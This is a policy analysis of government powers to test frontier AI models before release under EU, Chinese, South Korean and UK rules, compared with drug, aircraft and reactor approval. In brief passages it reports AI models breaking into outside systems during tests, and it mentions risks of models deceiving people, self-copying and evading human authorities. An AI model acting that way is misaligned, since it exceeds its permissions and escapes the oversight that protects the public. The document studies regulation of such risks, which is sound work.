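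The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. It allows access to the model's weights, which Article 92 doesn't mention, as well as to the computers that host the model and anything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission sets the deadline, and the provider may not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a request for weights would be hard to justify if querying the model through an interface were enough.

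Under Article 93, the Commission may then request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", although those measures are more drastic. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

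The Act calls all these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. A company could therefore refuse a recall and keep selling while the Commission decided how much to fine it.

The implementing regulation adds a stronger power for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act.

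It is uncertain whether this power would survive a court challenge. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, argued in April that the draft regulation went beyond the Act, which allows interim measures against AI systems but not against models. The final version kept the power. It relies on two clauses of the Act that authorise rules on how to conduct evaluations and fining proceedings, but a ban on releasing a model is hard to describe as a rule of either kind. The Commission could answer that the ban is only an urgent version of the restriction in Article 93, but that article refers to requests, not orders.

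### What a refusal could cost

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on models, fails to respond properly to a request for information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer that refuses the AI Office access to its model can be fined up to 3 per cent of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For any developer with a turnover of €500 million or less, including a laboratory with no sales, the maximum is €15 million.

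The Commission could impose fines far below these maximums. Article 101 doesn't specify whether a subsidiary's turnover includes that of its parent company. EU competition law usually counts the whole group's turnover, and doing the same here would greatly raise the maximum fine for a laboratory such as Google DeepMind.

The Commission must consider how long the violation lasted when it sets the fine, but the fine doesn't automatically grow each day, as it would under several American bills. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which in EU law are usually daily sums meant to make a company comply, but it sets no rate for them.

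The Commission decides on the fine itself, whereas under most of the American laws and bills an attorney general would have to go to court. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence. The provider can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years to act. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

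### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk but gives little detail on how to do so. In July 2025 the Commission published the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which fills in the details. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs the Code must write a general safety framework, much like those in the American state laws. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the framework to the AI Office within five business days.

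The developer must also write a report on each model. The report describes the model and its expected behaviour, the results of the risk assessment, the safeguards and the developer's reasons for concluding that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office must receive it by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

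CSET wrote that developers must carry out the risk process before releasing a new model in the EU or making a significant update, and that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". However, officials may read the full account only after release.

The Code also requires outside testing, which the Act itself does not, as CSIS points out. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a great deal because few people evaluate frontier models full-time. A developer that started looking late would find that exemption easier to claim, although the Code expects developers to start early.

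The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta declined to sign in July 2025 and complained that the Code went beyond the Act. A developer that hasn't signed must still meet all the Act's duties. It has to show that it does so by "alternative adequate means", and the Commission judges whether those means suffice.

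Signing the Code makes it easier to know what the Commission expects. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. But signing is not a defence by itself. The Commission's promise of leniency for signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment ended in August 2026.

### Whether the AI Office sees a model before release

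The Act doesn't give the AI Office routine access to models before release. No provider has to submit a model for testing, and Article 92 sets no period in which officials may examine one. Officials have to request access, and they need one of the two grounds for an evaluation.

It is less clear whether they could ask for a model that is still in development. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A developer could argue that Article 92 does not cover its unreleased model.

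The Commission reads the law more broadly, and its guidelines apply a provider's duties from the start of the main training run, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The two-week notice supports this reading, because it would make little sense if the Act did not cover models until their release. But a developer's duty to assess a model early is different from an official power to use it, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

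A developer's internal use of a model may also give the Commission grounds for access. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as on the market once its provider puts it into service in the provider's own system. The exception for purely internal work doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore claim access to a frontier model that a developer was already using in its Paris office, but its claim would be much weaker if the developer used the model only in California.

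With invented dates, a developer that has signed the Code might proceed as follows:

- On 1 March 2027, it learns that a planned training run will exceed 10^25 operations.
- By 15 March, it notifies the Commission.
- By 12 April, it finishes its safety framework, which it sends to the AI Office within five business days.
- On 1 September, it releases the model in the EU and sends the AI Office at least an interim report.
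- By 22 September, it sends the full report if the AI Office has accepted the delay.

In this case the AI Office knows about the model for more than five months before its release, but its staff may not have used it. The developer might agree to let officials test it earlier, which is also how CAISI gets access in the United States. The Commission would have more leverage than CAISI to secure such an agreement, because it could threaten an interim order. But it would first need some evidence that the developer had broken the Act, and without access to the model that evidence would have to come from documents or informants.

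### The AI Office and its experts

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* shows that the Act defines the office as a function of the Commission. The Act also treats any reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. Its staff can investigate, but the Commission's political leaders are responsible for a fine or a recall. This gives the office more weight than a small agency would have, but it also means trade negotiations with Washington could influence a decision about an American company.

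When the Commission set out the office's structure in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. Only some of them would work on the safety of frontier models, because the office also promotes AI research and helps apply the rest of the Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office now has a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it could learn about problems that developers leave out of their reports.

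A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. The panel can send a formal alert about a model, which may lead to a designation or an evaluation. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider.

The Commission may also hire outside experts to carry out evaluations. It normally chooses them through an open call, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The experts must be independent of providers. To assess this, the Commission considers shared ownership or staff and any contracts with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. A past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. That is probably unavoidable, since many of the best evaluators have worked for the companies they would be examining, but it leaves the Commission to decide which ties are too close.

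CCIA Europe objects to appointing panel members to investigate models, because an expert who raises an alert about a model could then be paid to investigate it. The Act expressly allows such appointments, so the objection is to the Act itself. The Commission could reduce the problem by choosing panel members who had no part in the alert.

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, and is discussing this with Anthropic and OpenAI. Until these are ready, evaluations that need a model's weights would be difficult to run safely outside the developer's systems.

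### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers for a year. It said it would continue them and use its new formal powers only where the dialogues were not sufficient.

The Commission used the mildest of those powers, the request for information, within a month. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which fell on the weekend when Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn. Mätzler's date is more likely to be when companies received them.

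According to Mondaq, the Commission asked some of the leading developers, which it has not named, about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined the informal dialogues about copyright and the missing summaries. Some news reports say all 30 companies were asked about safety, but according to Mondaq's more detailed account, most of the requests were not about safety.

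The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead developers. Under some other parts of the Act, a company may ignore a simple request and can be fined only for a false or misleading answer. But Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose models to answer, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine those that don't.

The requests followed the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern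 mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over particular incidents.

On 11 October Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies. None of these accounts, the latest being Mätzler's from 2 December, mentions a fine, a formal evaluation or a restricted model. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so the lack of reported action is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

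### Whether the law acts too late

The summer's break-ins are the best evidence that the Act intervenes too late. They happened during testing, when the Commission's right to examine a model is most doubtful. A model report submitted on release day would not have helped, and it would also come too late for a model with published weights.

Providers also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so Regnier exaggerated when he said that the Act was "fully enforced".

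Virkkunen replies that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the EU has enough tools to deal with systems that get out of control. She is right that developers' duties begin early. A company that failed to secure its test environment could be in breach long before release, and it might owe a fine even if nobody outside the company had used the model. But these early duties mainly help the Commission punish failures it already knows about. To find failures in advance, officials still depend heavily on what developers tell them.

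If Congress copies the European approach, it could address this gap by adding a sentence stating that officials may evaluate a model from a fixed number of days before release. This would resolve most of the uncertainty without requiring officials to approve the release.

### Whether it burdens developers too much

Industry complains that officials could demand too much, too quickly. CCIA Europe wanted officials to use an interface as the normal method of access, and to get weights or source code only as a last resort. It called giving them the same level of access as a provider's own employees "a dangerous precedent".

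The Commission made some concessions in the final regulation. It gave providers at least 21 days instead of 14 to answer preliminary findings, though CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. It also required access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives and let providers object to an expert who lacks independence or expertise. But it kept the full list of possible types of access and did not bar an expert from examining several competing companies.

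The dispute over activity logs is harder to resolve. The Commission may order a provider to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's testers do. Secrecy is useful because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them. CCIA Europe objects that logs help detect intruders and that the Act itself requires good cybersecurity. The final regulation allows these orders only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. It would be better to keep the logs but store them where only the Commission or a neutral third party could read them.

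The broader burden depends on how the Commission uses its powers. A well-funded developer that has signed the Code already does much of the required work, and the most intrusive access remains hypothetical. Smaller companies may find the paperwork harder, and the EU's compute threshold does not exempt companies with low revenue. As computing gets cheaper, more of them will exceed the threshold unless the Commission raises it.

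## China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Chinese officials routinely test chatbots before their public release, which the EU's AI Office may have no right to do. South Korea has a frontier AI statute with very small fines. The United Kingdom has no such statute but has one of the strongest government testing teams.

### Which Chinese services must file

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023. The measures cover anyone who offers the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio or video, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They have no threshold for training compute, capability or revenue, so a start-up's image generator can have the same duties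 as a frontier model.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase roughly means services that can influence what people think or help them organise. According to Bit Wise's article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, officials generally apply the phrase to all generative AI that the public can use, and perhaps to some products for businesses.

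The Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally indefinitely without filing. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, the system also excludes overseas operations and non-public research, such as military work.

The Measures don't mention published weights. They regulate services, and it isn't obvious that posting weights for others to download is a service. A developer could argue that it may publish its weights immediately and make a filing only for the chatbot it runs itself.

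### How a service gets through

Providers of generative AI have to make an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a generative AI filing with its provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing". The algorithm filing began in 2022 with rules for recommendation systems, which gave companies ten working days after launch to complete it. Bit Wise describes the algorithm filing as largely a formality.

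The generative AI filing is much harder. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. Their accounts suggest roughly these steps:

1. The company tests its own service. It submits a report on the results, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
2. It creates test accounts so that officials can question the model. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing to other bodies.
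3. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and officials test it again.
4. The CAC accepts the filing once it is satisfied, and the service can open to the public.

ChinaTalk reports that filing usually takes two to five months, longer than the 45 days in Senator Warner's September bill. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* estimates the cost at tens of thousands of yuan, or several thousand dollars, which hardly matters to a large laboratory but could strain a student start-up. Many local governments offer support to companies that have filed, so some can recover part of the money.

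By August 2024, 190 services had completed the generative AI filing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 by the end of 2025, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives 1,245 by 31 October 2026. About 500 services therefore completed the filing in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Another 955 apps and features had used a lighter procedure. It lets a product that only calls an already filed model register with the local office.

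These totals don't show how many models officials have tested. According to ChinaTalk, the records track families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry and most updates don't appear. A developer might file a modest model and later replace it with a far more capable one under the same name. Under a national standard, providers are supposed to repeat their safety assessment after an important update, but they conduct it themselves.

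### Registration or approval

The Interim Measures require assessment and filing, but no clause lets the CAC refuse. Scholars disagree about how this works in practice. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan concluded that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model.

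The lawyers' accounts of repeated testing support Sheehan. If the lawyers are right, China requires approval for public services and sets no fixed deadline for an answer. One lawyer said it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again. A company could therefore wait for months without receiving a formal refusal that it could challenge. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate.

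However, the interviews are more than two years old, and some contradicted each other. The lawyers described a process that kept changing and differed between companies. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline it and reduce companies' costs, which may partly explain why the pace of filings has increased since then.

Compulsory testing has not stopped Chinese developers from building competitive models, though American opponents of such testing often warn that it would help China win the AI race. China's experience is only weak evidence that Congress could require testing without setting American developers back much, because a serious test for biological or cyber risks would take more work than the Chinese checks. Bit Wise also suggests that some companies may launch abroad while they wait for approval at home.

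### What the tests look for

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, is the best guide to what officials want. It took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu, and Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud companies helped draft it. The standard is not legally binding but is meant to support the filing process.

It lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or spreading pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Another twelve cover business violations, such as copyright infringement, and harm to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

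Providers must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14 risks. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a model can't pass by avoiding every sensitive subject. Providers must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. They may not train on a data source if more than 5 per cent of a sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" material.

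*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, relays advice from the technology company NetEase that provincial offices often demand higher scores than the written minimum. A 2024 draft of the standard required models to refuse more than 95 per cent of the questions they should refuse, and NetEase recommended at least 97 per cent. The draft did not require testers to try to trick a model into giving a forbidden answer.

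A 90 per cent pass mark makes some sense for ordinary content, because a chatbot that occasionally gives an offensive answer may still be useful. It would be a poor test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, since one correct set of instructions could be enough. The standard also measures how a model normally behaves, not what it could do with its safeguards removed.

### How far catastrophic risk has entered the standards

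According to Bit Wise, a Chinese standards committee's February 2024 technical document told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware, or help create biological or chemical weapons. The document gave no further details, and the draft national standard that followed in May left the passage out.

The 31 risks in the final standard do not specifically include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Some of the listed risks, such as endangering national security and promoting terrorism, could still apply to these dangers. A separate framework that Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025 discusses weapons knowledge and loss of control, but it is voluntary guidance.

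Chinese officials don't publish what their own tests cover. The tests might look for catastrophic risks, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to come first. China's guidance on emergencies has a similar focus. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes four levels of incident and gives grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks as examples of serious ones.

Mondaq also describes an August 2025 draft that would require a second, expert review of some research projects, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems, after they pass an initial ethics review. This check would come earlier than the Interim Measures, which don't apply to such projects until they become a public service. But an ethics committee learns much less about a model's abilities by reading a research proposal than it would by testing the model.

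### Penalties and enforcement in 2026

China's Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Under Article 21, officials apply the penalties in other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law. If those statutes have no suitable penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they must order it to suspend the service. They can also arrange to block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

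Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, for certain violations with especially serious consequences. A new article on AI supports the technology's development and calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety assessment. The article sets state policy and doesn't require developers to test for catastrophic risks.

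Mondaq found that Chinese penalties in 2025 mostly concerned content and missing filings. In Shanghai, major platforms had removed more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents under the regulator's guidance by June 2025. That month, the regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a chat app with virtual characters, over vulgar content.

Enforcement has become stricter in 2026, especially for labels on AI-generated content, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). At the end of April the CAC began a four-month campaign against harmful AI content. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that officials would also check whether large models were registered, how their developers reviewed safety, and whether their training data was secure.

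China has also added rules for services that imitate human personalities, effective 15 July according to the South China Morning Post. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) describes a draft that required security assessments at launch, after major technical changes, and when a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Rules for frontier models could also require new assessments as a system changes or spreads, because repeated checks are harder to avoid than a single filing.

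### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act directly addresses the most advanced models. The Act and its enforcement decree, which supplies the details, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US government's International Trade Administration.

The Act puts safety duties on "high-performance" AI. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) gives a threshold of 10^26 operations, taken from the government's notice of the draft decree. Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (December 2025) reported that the science ministry would keep the draft largely unchanged.

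Companies above the threshold must manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life, and report to the ministry on how they have done so. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* attributes these duties to Article 32. Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" systems, those used in critical fields such as energy, transport and finance. A system can fall under both sets of rules.

The safety duties may not have applied to anyone at first. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. That is surprising, because the three models that Epoch AI later listed above 10^26 operations already existed. The Herald describes training compute as one of several indicators, so these models may not have met the others. Alternatively, the government may not have accepted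 outside estimates of their compute.

The claim in the Herald's headline is also doubtful. The EU's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk began to apply in August 2025, five months before the Korean law took effect, although the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for breaking them.

The Act gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute a legal basis, and the Herald reports that the institute will oversee assessments of safety and trustworthiness. Article 32 requires developers to manage risks and submit reports, but it doesn't require them to let the institute use a model before release or to pass a test before releasing it.

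The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Framework Act is 30 million won, or about $20,300. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for it: failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a local representative when a foreign company must have one, and ignoring a corrective order. A developer that neglected its safety duties would therefore be fined only if it disobeyed a corrective order.

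Even that penalty is on hold, because the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* announced a grace period of at least one year for fines. The law firm Shin & Kim describes a broader pause that also covers investigations and corrective orders, which matches the Herald's account. The period runs until at least 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it. The duties still apply because the ministry rejected calls to suspend them.

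The ministry presents the law mainly as a way to help the domestic industry grow while setting basic safeguards, and it prefers advice to punishment. This approach is reasonable for introducing small companies to unfamiliar rules, but less convincing for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, which can afford lawyers and would hardly notice a $20,300 fine.

The requirement to appoint a local representative may be more useful than the fine, since it gives officials someone in the country to contact about a foreign model. The legislature can also strengthen the Act later by amending it. It has already amended the Act once, but Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that the changes in force since 21 July include public bodies' purchases of AI and support for people who have difficulty using it.

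### The UK's AI Security Institute

UK AISI grew out of a government taskforce that began work in April 2023. The OECD dates the institute itself to the Bletchley Park summit that November and describes it as the first government-backed body of its kind. It was called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, when ministers renamed it and expanded its work on cybersecurity and the hostile use of AI. Its main job is to test frontier models before and after release.

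The AI Security Institute has far more resources than CAISI. It lists £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from leading AI companies. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, so it can run large experiments itself without having to rely on a developer's results.

The UK institute's access to models depends on voluntary agreements. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let the institute examine models before public release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August that Britain and the United States were the only countries with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

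The institute can't compel a developer to provide a model, to wait for the tests to finish or to fix a problem they reveal. The developer can also decide how early the testers get access and how much of the system they see. A company that withdrew from its agreement would not owe a fine.

Foreign governments can also interrupt the arrangement. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the latest models. On 12 October, Narayan announced that UK AISI had resumed its work, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that the resumption followed work with developers and the US government.

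A British access law might not have prevented the interruption. An American company would probably obey a ban at home over a duty in Britain, and delay the British release. The delay would protect the British public from an untested product, but the institute still wouldn't learn what the model could do. Criminals or hostile states might also use the model from elsewhere against British targets.

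There are good arguments for keeping the voluntary system. It has let the institute test models without the legal disputes that may slow the EU's AI Office. Companies may also share more with experts who can't punish them. But the system works only while developers and the US government see a benefit in it, and a developer with something alarming to hide has the most reason to withdraw.

### The promised frontier AI bill

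The Labour government promised legislation in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for Parliament soon after it took office. The legislation would put requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion piece from March 2026, reports that a draft bill expected at the end of 2024 never appeared, and neither did a consultation expected in autumn 2025.

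The summer's break-ins by AI agents put more pressure on ministers. In August, Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider compulsory testing before release if regulation seemed likely to help, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He said public safety mattered more than the choice of mechanism.

The UK government still had no AI bill in September. Its AI update of 7 September didn't list one, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no movement towards one under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Ministers had rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models. They chose to rely on voluntary testing and existing regulators while keeping legislation as an option.

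The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called on 14 September for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It had been examining whether existing regulators could protect people's rights. Computer Weekly reported from a hearing in February that at least 13 UK regulators dealt with AI, but none was dedicated to it. The head of the equality regulator told the committee that a lack of resources was the greatest obstacle. In evidence published by Parliament, another witness called the government's public position on AI "uncritical and deregulatory".

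The committee has a strong case on fragmentation, since none of those regulators is responsible for checking a frontier model before release. But a comprehensive bill would also have to cover issues such as discrimination and privacy, which could take years to negotiate. A short bill on access to frontier models would leave many human rights problems unsolved, but it could pass much sooner.

A more drastic proposal is already before Parliament. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban artificial superintelligence. The bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, defines this as AI able to damage national security by overcoming or evading human authorities. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, which this one lacked in September.

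The government changed its position slightly in October, when Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and proposed changes to a cybersecurity bill that could require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. She noted that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, not to the company whose model carried it out.

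In November a House of Commons committee on business and science produced the most detailed plan so far. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator that could require independent checks, pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service. UK AISI would remain separate and supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.

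Keeping the two bodies apart could preserve some of the trust between UK AISI and developers, but not all of it, because companies would know that the institute's findings could lead to an order from the regulator. The plan would, however, give officials a way to act when a test went badly, which they now lack.

### A refusal in each country

If a developer refused to let officials test its new model before release, it could not lawfully open the service to the public in mainland China, although it could still use the model internally or launch it abroad. In South Korea, the refusal would not break any rule. If the developer also neglected its risk management duties, the ministry could order it to comply once the grace period ended, then fine it up to 30 million won if it disobeyed the order. In Britain, UK AISI could only repeat its request for access.

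China's compulsory filing gives its officials the most power over a release, but they appear to use it mainly to control content. British testers look for the dangers that worry most supporters of frontier AI laws, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, but they need the developer's permission. South Korea has a statute that its legislature could build on, but neither its fines nor its safety institute currently gives developers much reason to show officials a model early.

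## How medicines, aircraft and reactors are approved

China makes developers of public chatbots wait for officials to accept their filings before releasing them. American companies must similarly wait for approval to sell a new medicine, fly passengers in a new airliner or start a reactor. Supporters of an approval rule for frontier models often cite the agencies that regulate these products.

### Medicines

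A company must show, with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, that a new drug is safe and works for a stated use. After laboratory and animal tests, the company gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 30 days to object before it tries the drug on people. Human trials usually have three phases. In the first, researchers look for a safe dose in a few dozen volunteers. In the second, they look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients. In the third, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people.

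The company runs and pays for the trials. FDA staff then examine the data, often reanalyse it, and inspect factories and some trial sites.

The trials take years, but the review is much shorter. The FDA aims to decide within ten months, or six for a priority drug. For a drug with a new active ingredient, that period starts after a 60-day initial check. These targets come from commitments the FDA makes when Congress renews its power to charge fees. If the agency misses its target, the company still can't sell the drug without approval.

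The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists a fee of about $4.6 million for an application with clinical data in the 2027 fiscal year, and an annual programme fee of $416,857. The base revenue for that year is about $1.5 billion, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Companies owe the application fee when they apply, so the FDA collects it whether or not it approves the drug. The FDA sets its rates so that applications bring in only 20 per cent of the total.

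After approval, companies must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the FDA can require further studies. Trials can miss serious dangers. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, because a later study linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Forcing a company to withdraw a drug can take years. A study in 2019 failed to confirm that Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, worked. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020 but did not finish doing so until 2023.

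Selling an unapproved drug is a crime, and the government can also seize the stock or ask a court to stop the sales. Civil penalties have a smaller role. A company that breaks rules on follow-up studies or safety plans faces a statutory maximum of $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before inflation adjustments. If it continues after a warning, the total can reach $10 million.

### Aircraft

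*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes the three certificates a new airliner needs. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer must show through analysis, inspections and test flights that the design meets detailed federal standards. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets as about once in a billion flight hours.

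The FAA lets approved employees of the manufacturer carry out many checks on its behalf, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. According to the Department of Transportation, the FAA still "makes all key decisions" and focuses its own involvement where it would add most to safety.

Certifying a new aircraft design often takes five years or more, and there is no fixed deadline like the FDA's. A manufacturer that modifies an old design can apply for an amended certificate and may avoid a complete new investigation.

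A type certificate normally lasts indefinitely, but the FAA continues to monitor the aircraft. Airlines and repair stations must report serious defects. The agency can order inspections, repairs or software updates on every aircraft of that type, or ground them all.

In 2024, Congress raised the FAA's general maximum fine for a large company from $25,000 to $75,000 per violation. A manufacturer that knowingly withholds safety-critical information from the agency faces up to $1 million per violation.

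### Reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires "reasonable assurance" that a reactor will adequately protect the public. Under the traditional procedure, a company needs a construction permit to build the plant and an operating licence to run it. It can instead apply for a combined licence, but before loading fuel it must prove that it built the plant as promised.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review the applicant's safety analysis, and a committee of outside experts gives a second opinion. The applicant pays for the staff's time by the hour.

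The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The first entered commercial service in 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors.

Once a plant opens, the commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors there. They can walk into the control room, read the records and watch repairs. But even inspectors who work at a plant for years can miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. Neither the company nor the resident inspectors had noticed it earlier.

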